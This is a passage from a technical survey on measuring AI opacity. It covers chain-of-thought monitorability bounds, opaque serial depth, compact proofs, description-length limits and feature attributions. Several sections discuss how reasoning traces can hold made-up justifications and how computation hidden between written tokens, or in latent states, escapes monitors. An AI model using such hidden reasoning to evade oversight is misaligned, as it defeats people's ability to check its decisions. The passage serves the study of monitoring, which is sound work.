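Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, measure how much this visible trace Z tells a reader about the output O, beyond what the prompt X already does:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z).

This is Jung and Nardelli's formula with the prompt as the user's knowledge and the trace as the explanation.

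To estimate how much information a trace provides about an output, Anwar and colleagues sample 16 traces for the same prompt. They compare the output's probability after its own trace with its average probability after all 16. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the trace provides log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits. The estimate cannot exceed log₂(16) = 4 bits, even if the trace provides more.

Suppose a model writes letters to declined applicants. Each letter gives either missed payments or card use as the main reason, and either invites the applicant to reapply or doesn't. If the four combinations are equally likely given the prompt, these two choices have 2 bits of entropy. If the trace reveals the reason but gives no information about the invitation, I(O; Z | X) is 1 bit. This helps a reader who wants to know the reason, but not one who wants to know whether the letter invites the applicant to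 reapply.

Anwar and colleagues prove the general result. Let Y be the property that the reader wants to predict, and assume that it depends only on the output and the prompt. Then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The first term on the right is information about the property, and the second is information about the rest of the output. For the invitation, the first is 0 bits and the second is 1 bit. Neither term can be negative, so if I(O; Z | X) is zero, the trace carries no information about any property of the output. The trace can therefore help the reader only if I(O; Z | X) is positive, but a positive value isn't sufficient, because all the information may be about the rest of the output.

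They also limit how much the trace can improve the accuracy of an ideal reader. The improvement over the prompt alone is at most

√(2 × I(Y; Z | X)),

with information in nats, where 1 bit is 0.69 nats. A trace with 0.01 bits about the property can raise accuracy by at most 12 percentage points. For a yes-or-no property the bound is useful only below about 0.18 bits, since accuracy can't improve by more than 50 points anyway.

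Information may also leave the reader's accuracy unchanged. Suppose 90 percent of letters contain an invitation, and the trace shows whether the chance that a particular letter contains one is 80 or 100 percent, each equally often. The trace provides 0.11 bits of information, but the reader's best guess is "yes" in both cases.

A high value of I(O; Z | X) doesn't mean that the trace explains the output. Anwar and colleagues point out that the value can be positive because the trace contains parts of the answer or a justification that the model made up afterwards. A trace that included the answer's letter would provide all 2 bits but might not show why the model chose it.

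Conversely, a helpful trace can score zero. If a model always answers 391 when asked for 17 × 23, its output has no entropy given the prompt, so I(O; Z | X) is 0 even if the trace sets out every step of the multiplication. This is the public-weights problem again, since the formula is defined for a reader who already knows what the model answers to each prompt.

### Information present and information extracted

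A real reader may also miss information that the trace contains. Anwar and colleagues compare such a reader with an ideal one who knows exactly how likely each output is after each trace. They prove that the difference between the two readers' predictions, measured as an average divergence in nats, is at most the sum of two errors:

- The information gap is the error in the reader's beliefs about which output will follow the trace.
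- The elicitation error is the error in recognising the property, even when the output is in front of the reader.

For example, suppose a trace makes a letter about card use 90 percent likely, but the reader infers only 60 percent. The information gap is 0.33 bits. A reader who sees the finished letter but doesn't recognise a vaguely worded invitation to reapply makes an elicitation error. If the information gap and the elicitation error add up to S nats, the real reader's accuracy is at most √(2S) below the ideal reader's.

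The information gap disappears if the reader uses the model itself to predict the output from the trace. This can help an automated reader, but a person who relies on the model's prediction may still not understand the trace.

Measuring usable information can also reverse the ranking of trace and output. An ideal reader never learns more about Y from the trace than from the output, since Y depends only on the output and the prompt, but a limited reader might. If a model writes a long computer program, the limited reader may learn more from a trace that describes the program's method in plain words than from the code.

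In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) make a similar division without using bits. A language model rates each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and for legibility (whether a person could understand it unaided). The overall score is the geometric mean of the two ratings, so a trace with full coverage and a legibility of 1 scores 2, and a trace with a legibility of 0 scores 0 regardless of its coverage.

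Coverage requires the trace to include the steps needed to reach the output, but the network may have taken different ones. Between written words, a model may do a great deal of computation that never appears in the trace, and opaque serial depth measures this computation.

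## Opacity as hidden computation and description length

Researchers can measure the computation a language model does between written words without measuring how well anyone predicts the result. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations that passes through no interpretable step. Other researchers ask how short a proof about a model, or a full description of it, could be. Opaque serial depth and proof length are both counted in operations. Description length is measured in bits of program text, which are different from bits of uncertainty.

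### Counting steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a model as a circuit of gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The function can have several pieces, as ReLU does, if each piece is smooth enough to have a Taylor series. Gates that don't depend on each other's results can run at the same time, so the depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. In the bank's model, one gate computes −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments), another computes 2 × (share of card limit in use), and a third adds the results, so the depth is 2.

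The depth of a network is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function:

depth(F) = minimum, over circuits that compute F, of the longest path.

The circuit's size must grow at most polynomially with the number of parameters. Otherwise, a huge lookup table of every input and its output would make a very long computation look shallow.

For a language model, the analyst also marks some points in the computation as interpretable, usually the input and output tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one interpretable point and the next. A model that writes a thousand words of reasoning has the same opaque serial depth as a single pass through the network at the same context length, because each written token counts as an interpretable point.

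Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible, so researchers count the steps in the network as built, which gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' small example has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons, and one output:

- The first hidden layer takes one multiplication and one ReLU, or 2 steps.
- The second takes one multiplication, two rounds of addition to combine four numbers in pairs, and one ReLU, or 4 steps.
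- The output takes one multiplication and two rounds of addition, or 3 steps.

The depth is therefore at most 9. Its true value is 1, because with fixed weights this network is a piecewise linear function of a single number, and the rules allow any such function as one gate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the steps by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The bound for the 1-billion-parameter model is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the context. At the maximum context of 32,768 tokens, the bound is 4,490. The bound for the 27-billion-parameter model is 11,662. Most of the difference comes from the number of layers, 26 in the small model and 62 in the large one, since each layer adds between 169 and 199 steps in both.

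Other designs have very different growth rates. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of activations per token in a layer, and R the number of hidden reasoning steps. The table omits constant factors.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in words | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer with continuous latent reasoning | L × R × (log T + log D) |

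A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so its longest chain runs through the whole text. Going from a thousand tokens to a million multiplies T by a thousand but only doubles log T. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final hidden state back into its first layer without turning it into a word, so every reasoning step adds the depth of another full pass. If a model also keeps activations as a memory from one conversation to the next, its longest chain has no bound in terms of L, T and D.

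### Choosing the interpretable steps

Deciding which points count as interpretable requires judgment, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no precise definition exists. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a point's contents, and whether training pushed those contents to resemble human writing.

The decision can change the result enormously. DiffusionGemma is a diffusion language model that revises a whole block of tokens in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, an average of all token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) calculates the model's depth both ways and compares it with that of the Gemma model Google adapted it from.

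| Model | States between steps | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Not applicable | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma | Interpretable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma | Not interpretable | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma is thus either 1.1 or 28.6 times as deep as the ordinary model. The larger figure assumes the model runs all 48 steps, but it usually stops after 12 to 16.

To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues gave every token with a probability below 3 percent the same small weight, so that the vectors could carry information only about the more likely tokens. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall. In conversations from real users, even at the first step, over 85 percent of the more likely tokens matched or resembled a final token at the same position or within ten places of it. The criterion for resemblance was loose, covering the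 50 tokens with the most similar embeddings. The first result is stronger evidence because it shows that the model's performance doesn't depend on information hidden among the unlikely tokens.

Readable states still don't show how the model gets from one to the next. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence but to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In successful attempts, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the final text didn't include the digit that the later numbers depended on.

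Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) try to settle such cases by rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Their variant counts a point as interpretable if it is "natural-language-rooted", which requires three things. Pre-training must have taught the model to produce, at that point, text or other media that people understand. The model must still be limited there to tokens that acquired their meanings this way. And developers must not have changed the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its activations. DiffusionGemma has high depth under these rules because of its vectors, regardless of what experiments later find in them.

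The main advantage of the rules is that a developer can apply them before training a model, but they don't account for the effects of training. If reinforcement learning turns a model's written reasoning into gibberish, the model's depth by this measure stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend measuring separately how well people can monitor the reasoning.

They also allow more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. This lowers the upper bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had obtained 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with an automatic calculator, so one model has three valid upper bounds. A figure for a secret model is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and Sheffield and colleagues suggest stating it as a multiple of a public model's depth. OpenAI's chief scientist made a similar comparison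 in 2026, announcing that the depths of the computation graphs of the company's frontier models were within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

The choice of gates matters much less when comparing very different designs. By Sheffield and colleagues' count, no open model that reasons in words has a depth above 17,000, whereas a thousand steps of latent reasoning would multiply the depth of a single pass by a thousand.

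### Capacity for hidden reasoning

The calculator needs only a model's architecture, so a trained network and one with random weights get the same bound. Adebayo and colleagues counted it against a saliency method if randomising the weights left its maps largely unchanged. The depth bound ignores the weights by design, so it gives an upper limit on how much hidden serial reasoning a model could do but doesn't measure how much it does. Setting every weight in the smallest Gemma 3 model to zero would make its output constant but leave the bound at 4,490. The formal definition, which takes a minimum, would correctly give a constant function almost no depth, but researchers cannot compute that minimum for a real network.

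The count also includes steps that could not hide any reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers, and does this twice in each of its 61 layers. Each round of rescaling adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200. Because the operation has no learned parameters, Sheffield and colleagues regard the model's high score as a flaw in their definition. The count can also be too low, because depth ignores work done in parallel. A group of models that exchanged activations could do far more hidden computation than one model of the same depth, so Sheffield and colleagues propose also counting the total operations in such a system.

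Architectures should be compared under matching conditions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are probably shallower than dense ones. Their calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for one such model and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B, but the first had 28 layers and the second 48, which accounts for much of the gap. Using the same calculator, Engels and colleagues got a higher depth for the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B (21,235) than for the dense Gemma 4 31B (13,750).

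### Proofs that use an explanation

A measure based on a model's weights can distinguish a trained network from a random one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how much computation it takes to prove that a particular trained model reaches a certain accuracy. Running the model on every possible input proves it without any understanding. Someone who knows how the model works can deal with many inputs at once, so the proof can be shorter. They measure three quantities, none of them in bits:

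- Proof length is the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the guarantee.
- Tightness is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy.
- Unexplained dimensionality is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models had a single attention layer and were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. Their mechanism was simple. The attention that a model pays to a number grows about 3.4 times with each increase of 1, and the model then copies whichever number gets the most attention. The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof that used this knowledge to different degrees, including these four:

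| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Also assume the worst about numbers well below the largest | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Also approximate the attention scores | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |

The 2³⁰ dimensions in the first row correspond to a separate score for each of 64 answers to each of 16.8 million inputs. Knowing how the model's parts combine reduces the computation by a factor of about 4 million, while lowering guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next step reduces the computation only sixteenfold and lowers guaranteed accuracy by 25 points.

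The guarantee weakens because a proof must cover the worst case for everything it leaves unexplained, as in a deletion test that sets the unexplained parts to their most damaging values instead of zeros. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for models whose attention fitted the simple description more closely. This supports using tightness as a test of faithfulness, at least for networks as simple as these.

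Worst-case assumptions are also the main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models. The network produces its table of attention scores by multiplying several matrices. A simple approximation to the whole table has a small error, but a proof that approximates each matrix separately must allow for all the small errors adding up. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee useless. There may be no short explanation of why the errors cancel, so a proof can be long because of harmless noise or because of a mechanism that nobody has understood.

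Proofs have been more useful for comparing explanations of the same model. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) offers a new explanation of networks trained on a task from abstract algebra, and supports it by showing that the new explanation gives shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier ones. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to multilayer perceptrons, a kind of layer that the first study left out.

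Those proofs required people to analyze each model by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build such a proof from a crosscoder, an extension of the sparse autoencoder to many layers at once. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the proof's guarantee was informative for a single multilayer perceptron but not for the whole model. Even in small models, proof length depends on the best explanation found so far, so a better explanation might shorten the proof.

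### Explanations shorter than the model

Description length sets aside both proofs and observers. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. No algorithm can calculate K(f) for every function, but theorems about it might still set limits on explanation. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function g that stands in for the model f. The central theorem is that

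if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x,

where c is a constant. The proof is short. If g and f agreed on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

This is correct, but it follows from the definition of K and does not establish how large or frequent the errors are. An explanation of the bank's model that was wrong about one applicant in a billion would satisfy it. Rao adds that the worst error must be at least the smallest distance between the model's output and any other possible output. For a yes-or-no decision, this again means at least one wrong answer. For a continuous risk score, the smallest distance is zero, so the result rules nothing out.

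Rao considers models that assign a random yes or no to each of 2ⁿ inputs, and claims that for almost all of them, every explanation up to nearly 2ⁿ bits long is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. The proof works only for explanations up to about 18 percent of that length. The full claim is false, because a program could store 60 percent of the answers and give whichever answer is more common among the rest, and it would be wrong on at most 20 percent of the inputs. Trained models are also far from random, so even the valid part of the result is weak evidence about them.

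Rao's results for smooth functions have a similar gap. If L limits how fast the output can change and δ is the permitted error, then roughly (L/δ)ᵈ × log(L/δ) bits are enough to describe any such function of d features. This is an upper bound, and many functions need far fewer bits, so it does not establish Rao's conclusion that models with many features are hard to explain. The theorem meant to show that a large number of bits is necessary fails for constant functions, which meet all its conditions but which a one-line program reproduces exactly.

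The paper does support the conclusion that an explanation substantially shorter than the model's shortest program cannot be exact. It does not support its best-known conclusion, that no regulation can combine unrestricted capabilities, readable explanations and negligible error. The proof of that claim assumes that the unavoidable error grows with the gap between K(f) and K(g), which none of the theorems establishes.

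Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to how well the model performs. They require a completely faithful explanation, from which a computer can calculate the model's output probabilities as precisely as desired. Up to small terms, they prove that

The length of the explanation plus the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the correct answer is at least the average complexity of the correct answer given the question.

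The inequality holds because the explanation can be part of a compressed description of the answer. The explanation gives the model's probabilities, and a code based on those probabilities then identifies the answer. Together, the explanation and the code cannot be shorter than the shortest possible description of the answer.

Suppose the correct output is a fixed list of 1,000 yes-or-no answers with no pattern. A model that assigns probability 1 to every correct answer has a first term of 0, but a faithful explanation of it needs about 1,000 bits because it must specify every answer. A model that always assigns equal probability to yes and no has a first term of 1,000 bits, and one sentence explains it completely.

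The limit is weak for short outputs. An answer can always be described by writing it out in full, so the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than a typical answer. For the bank's yes-or-no decisions, that is about one bit. The inequality can require a long explanation only when outputs are long or when a large batch of questions and answers counts as a single case.

Suzuki and Wang treat a short description as necessary for understanding, but not sufficient. This matters for any measure of opacity based on description length. For example, if a pseudorandom generator with a short seed produces a network's weights, a short program describes the network exactly, but a person who reads that program may have no idea what the network will do.

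## Whether attributions add up to a measure of opacity

A bank that gives every declined applicant a list of reasons soon has thousands of attributions on file. If it could combine them into one figure for the model's opacity, it would not have to train an observer, count operations or search for short proofs. But no way of combining them works in general, because two models can have the same attributions and differ greatly in opacity. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

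1. A substitute for a measure of opacity is a rule that takes attributions and returns a figure, so it returns the same figure for any two models with the same attributions.
2. Some pairs of models have the same attributions but differ in opacity to the same observer.
3. Therefore, no such rule returns the right figure for every model.

This argument is original, as are the examples, calculations and replies to objections below without a named source. The first premise only states what a substitute is, but the second needs an example.

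### A threshold and a table

Suppose two models each receive a whole number from 0 to 1,023, with every number equally likely, and return 0 or 1. The threshold model returns 1 for every number from 512 up. The table model looks the number up in a randomly ordered list of 512 ones and 512 zeros. Both models have an average output of ½. If that average is the baseline, any method that satisfies completeness must give the only feature a credit of ½ when the output is 1 and −½ when it is 0.

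| | Threshold model | Typical table model |
|---|---|---|
| Credits over all inputs | ½ for half, −½ for half | ½ for half, −½ for half |
| Information in the number about the output | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Uncertainty left for a reader who can use one cutoff | 0 bits | More than 0.99 bits |
| Bits needed to specify the rule | 10 | About 1,019 |

The reader in the third row can choose any cutoff and predict one probability above it and another below it. This reader predicts the threshold model perfectly but does hardly better than guessing on the table model. The last row reflects how many rules of each kind exist. There are about a thousand cutoffs and about 2¹⁰¹⁹ balanced tables. Only a tiny fraction of those tables follow a simple pattern, such as returning 1 for every odd number.

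The two models are equally transparent to a clerk who has a printed copy of the table. The objection to the substitute still holds, because the premise requires only that the models differ in transparency for at least one observer.

A defender could also object that the feature is too coarse. Using the number's ten binary digits as features does separate the two models, because the threshold model depends only on the first digit, which gets all the credit, while the table model's credit spreads over all ten. But these finer features barely separate a typical table from a third model, which returns 1 when the number of ones among the digits is odd. If credit is measured in bits of information about the output, each digit gets 0.1 bits in the odd-or-even model and about 0.1 bits in the table. A person can predict the odd-or-even model by counting the ones, so a substitute would have to turn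 tiny differences in credit into a difference of nearly 1 bit in opacity.

Many models share attributions because an attribution keeps little of the information in the game it summarises. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) notes that the games on n players form a space with 2ⁿ − 1 dimensions, while the Shapley value returns n numbers. With ten features, it reduces 1,023 numbers to 10, which leaves 1,013 dimensions along which the game can change without changing any feature's credit. For example, the formulas x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, which Kumar and colleagues compared, have the same attribution at (1, 1, 1). Both are easy to read, so models that share an attribution need not differ in opacity.

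### Adding up bits

Attributions in bits are the most promising substitutes for an opacity measure, because many opacity measures are also in bits. Their total is also meaningful in the information game, where the value of a set of features is the information it carries about the output.

Two models can get identical attributions even if a reader needs both inputs to know one model's output and only one input to know the other's. The earlier exclusive-or (XOR) model returns 1 when two fair coins differ. Neither coin is informative alone, so whichever joins second adds 1 bit, and each gets a credit of ½ bit. In a second model, the two inputs are always equal and the output is their shared value. Whichever input joins first adds 1 bit and the other adds nothing, so each again gets ½ bit and the total is the same.

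The total is also the same for a much wider class of models. If a model is deterministic, its inputs leave no uncertainty about its output, so

sum of credits = I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = H(Y).

The sum equals the entropy of the output, which measures how varied the decisions are. For a deterministic model that declines 45 percent of applicants, the sum is 0.99 bits whether the model applies one cutoff or looks up each decision in an enormous table.

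Dividing the bits differently still gives the two models identical scores. Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, object that Shapley values shrink the importance of duplicated features, which misleads a scientist who wants to know what the data contain. For each feature, their method removes from the other features everything that depends on it, then measures the predictive information gained by adding the feature to what remains. In the copying model, removing one input's influence leaves nothing of the other, so each input has an importance of 1 bit and duplication no longer shrinks it. In the XOR model, the inputs are independent, so nothing is removed and each input again adds 1 bit.

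Attributions measured in units of the model's output have the same limitation. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes synergistic interactions between features from redundant ones and shows that the Shapley value divides both kinds equally among the features involved.

### Separating shared from joint information

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, tries to recover the distinction that the credits lose. Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, explain its four parts. Unique information comes from one feature only, and there is a separate amount for each of the two features. Redundant information is available from either feature, and synergistic information only from both together. The parts must satisfy three equations:

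I(X₁; Y) = unique₁ + redundant

I(X₂; Y) = unique₂ + redundant

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundant + synergistic.

Mages and Rohner (2024), in *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality*, use the same kind of decomposition to study how unevenly resources are distributed. They show that, with two features, a Shapley value is

credit = unique + ½ redundant + ½ synergistic.

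The formula explains why the XOR and copying models get the same credits: half a bit of synergy counts exactly as much as half a bit of redundancy. Here are both models, with two more in which the output carries 2 bits:

| Output | Information in each input alone | In both inputs | Credit to each | Unique to each | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two independent bits | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
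| One bit that both inputs repeat | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two independent bits, one from each input | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| An XOR, plus a separate bit that both inputs repeat | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows match in every column up to the credits, so even an analyst who kept the value of every set of features, instead of reducing them to Shapley values, could not tell these models apart. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) similarly notes that, for the model in the last row, subtracting the information in the separate inputs from the information in both gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, because the result is synergy minus redundancy and the two cancel.

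The decomposition has four unknowns but only three equations, so researchers have to add a definition of one part, and their definitions disagree. The last two rows of the table use the definition of Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay, known as BROJA. It defines the unique information of X₁ as the least information about the output that X₁ adds when X₂ is already known, across all joint distributions in which each feature, taken separately, has the same relationship with the output as in the real distribution.

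The earlier AND model, whose output is 1 only if two coins both land heads, shows how far the definitions can differ. Each coin alone carries 0.311 bits of information about the output, and the two together carry 0.811. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) calculates the range of answers that keep every part at zero or above. The table includes two rival measures of redundancy, Hi-Fi and I_dep.

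| Definition | Redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic | Credit to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi, the smallest redundancy possible | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 | 0.406 |
| I_dep | 0.082 | 0.229 | 0.271 | 0.406 |
| BROJA, here the largest possible | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.406 |

BROJA assigns no unique information because the two inputs have identical relationships with the output. Hi-Fi counts all 0.311 bits as unique because the inputs are independent of each other. Van Santen and colleagues consider both positions defensible, since the three measured quantities do not determine whether the inputs carry the same content. The disagreement dates back to at least 2011, when *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* reported values of both 0.189 and 0.5 bits for the synergy of AND. All definitions with nonnegative parts agree on the XOR and copying models.

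The problem is worse for larger models because the number of parts rises steeply with the number of features, from 4 for two features to 18 for three and 7,579 for five. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe the full calculation as intractable for six or more variables. They add that some of the requirements behind rival definitions are incompatible, so an analyst has to choose a definition to suit the problem. One practical alternative, the O-information, measures the balance between redundancy and synergy as a single number but does not give the amount of each.

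Even a perfect measure of synergy would not measure opacity. Every nonnegative decomposition gives the AND model at least 0.189 bits of synergy, yet a reader who can only add up a score for each input can predict AND as accurately as desired. The reader gives each input the same weight and sets the cutoff between the total for one input equal to 1 and the total for two. The same reader cannot predict XOR at all. Riedl and Rosas also describe research on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens in a language model. Synergy between heads was concentrated in the middle layers of trained models and absent from networks with random weights, but its absence does not make a random network easier to understand.

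Decomposition can still answer questions that a total cannot. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, use it to find steps in a model's written reasoning that repeat earlier ones. They score each step as

redundant − η × max(unique, synergistic),

where the quantities are information about the final answer and η is at least 1. On a set of annotated examples, this identified repetitive steps with an accuracy more than 10 percentage points above that of methods based on similarity or total information gain. They also count the repetitive steps to get one score for a whole trace. On school mathematics problems, this score had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.95 with the length of the reasoning, depending on the model. Some correlation is to be expected, because a longer trace contains more steps to count. The score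 is useful for cutting wasted computation, but a repetitive trace may be very easy to follow.

### Scoring the shape of a map

Another approach ignores the total and asks how widely a map spreads its credit. A common way to measure this is to divide the absolute value of each credit by the sum of all the absolute values, to get shares pᵢ, and then calculate

map entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy of the attributions is 0 if one feature receives all the attribution and log₂ n if all n features receive equal shares. A sparse map is not a reliable sign of a simple model, since a very complex model can produce a sparse map and a very simple one can spread attribution evenly over every feature.

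A model that returns the average of 1,000 inputs can be explained in one sentence. At a point where every input is one unit above the baseline, each input gets a credit of 0.001, so the map entropy is log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits, the highest possible. If the table model is given 999 additional inputs that it never uses, all the credit goes to one input and the map entropy is 0 bits, yet specifying the rule still takes about 1,019 bits. Ranking the two models' opacity by map entropy would therefore put them in the wrong order. Map entropy also measures how credit is spread across inputs, not anyone's uncertainty about the model.

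More elaborate scores take the arrangement of the credit into account. For *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality* (2026), Mesgari, Ma and colleagues kept the fifth of an image's pixels with the largest credits and joined them with the shortest possible network of lines. They calculated

compactness = (number of pixels / total length of the lines) × (1 / √area),

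where the area is that of the smallest convex shape around the pixels, and multiplied the result by a constant. The score is high when the pixels form a few tight clusters in a small part of the picture. Two maps with almost identical scores on an older measure of complexity, 50,172 and 50,176, had compactness scores of 160.6 and 124.9.

If compactness measured the opacity of a network, it would not depend on which attribution method the researcher used. These are the average scores over 250 photographs:

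| Method | ResNet34 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 265 | 198 |
| SHAP | 116 | 118 |
| Integrated gradients | 116 | 118 |

Mesgari and colleagues present compactness as a measure of how legible an attribution map is and say it is unrelated to faithfulness. They found no consistent correlation between compactness and scores on the deletion test ROAD, and they have not yet checked the measure against human readers' judgments. For ResNet34, changing the attribution method more than doubles the compactness score, while changing the network barely affects the score when the method is integrated gradients. Grad-CAM scores highest largely because it enlarges a coarse grid, which produces smooth blobs.

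In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan compute one number for a whole model from its attributions. They compare each image's saliency map with the region that people consider relevant, then average the results over a dataset. One version of the score measures how much the two overlap, and the other measures how often the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside that region.

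To test the second version, Bang and colleagues trained two networks on handwritten digits with a small coloured square in the corner. During training, the square's colour always matched the digit for one network and was random for the other. When the colours matched the digits, both networks were over 98 percent accurate. The top pixel fell on the digit in 69.9 percent of images for the network trained with random colours, but in only 4.8 percent for the network trained with matching colours. Bang and colleagues therefore detected the shortcut without guessing in advance what it was.

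This is a useful check on whether a model relies on the right evidence, but a model with a worse score can be less opaque. The network with the poor score mostly follows a colour code with ten entries, which anyone could memorise, while the better-aligned network has learned something about the shapes of digits that nobody could write down so briefly. Bang and colleagues also point out that a network can focus on the right object for the wrong reason, such as recognising apples only by their colour.

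Alignment scores depend on the attribution method too. Across 195 image classifiers, the average overlap ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients. With Grad-CAM, which could be applied to only 150 of the models, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, partly because their gradient maps consist of rectangular patches.

### Larger collections of attributions

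A natural reply is to credit interactions too. *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* (Ay, Polani and Virgo, 2019) divides the information about an output among sets of features as well as single ones. In the XOR model, this method gives 1 bit to the pair and nothing to either input. In the copying model, it gives ½ bit to each input and nothing to the pair, so the credits now distinguish the two models.

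The attributions do not show other differences. In the AND model, each input gets 0.406 bits and the pair gets none, because the pairwise relationships among the three variables already determine their joint distribution. Ay and colleagues also note that their method has no term for redundancy. Whether two inputs repeat the same bit or provide different bits, they get equal credit individually and none as a pair, although the totals differ.

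If there are few features, an analyst could include a term for every set of them and so keep the whole game. But this changes nothing for the threshold and table models, because they have only one feature and so no interactions to add.

Attributions do much better when a model is additive, meaning that its output is a constant plus a separate contribution from each feature. The bank's linear model is the simplest case. In the opening section's first comparison, the credits were 1.6 for a difference of two missed payments and 1.2 for a difference of 0.6 in the share of the limit in use. Dividing each credit by the difference gives the model's exact coefficients, 0.8 and 2, and the baseline score of −2.4 then gives the constant, −3. Anyone who knows that the model is linear can reconstruct the whole model from one attribution and work out any measure of opacity that depends only on the function.

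For other additive models, the analyst needs a credit for each value of each feature. With 20 features of ten values each, that is 200 credits for 10²⁰ possible records. These credits are enough to predict every output, but how easily a person can grasp them depends on the shape of each feature's contribution. The table model is also additive, since it has only one feature, whose contribution is the table.

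An analyst could also collect the attribution for every possible input, together with the input itself. Since the credits and the baseline output add up to F(x), the full collection determines the function. The analyst could use it to tell the threshold model from the table model and, in principle, to calculate how uncertain any given reader is about the outputs. But the collection for the table model has 1,024 entries, one for each answer in the table, so it is a copy of the model in another form and just as hard to grasp. The analyst could have done the same calculation from the outputs alone.

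Even this collection would not capture some kinds of opacity. Suppose one language model scores loan applications by writing out its reasoning in ordinary words, and another computes exactly the same scores without writing anything. Shapley values depend only on the scores, so the two models have the same attributions for every application and every baseline. The second model can have a much greater opaque serial depth, because no readable text interrupts its computation.

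A statistical link is still possible. Among the models that people train, those with sparse maps might usually be easier to predict, and a bank might accept an approximate indicator that is easy to compute. To establish such a link, researchers would need to measure the same reader's uncertainty about many models and show that the maps predict it for models outside the original sample. Plausible links can fail this kind of test. For example, Bang and colleagues expected networks with better-aligned maps to transfer more easily to a new set of images, but found no correlation.

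A correlation could also break down once developers had a reason to improve the score. For example, a developer could encode an entire loan application as one number and make that number the model's only feature. Every map would then have zero entropy, but the model would be as hard to understand as before.

### From an aggregate back to attributions

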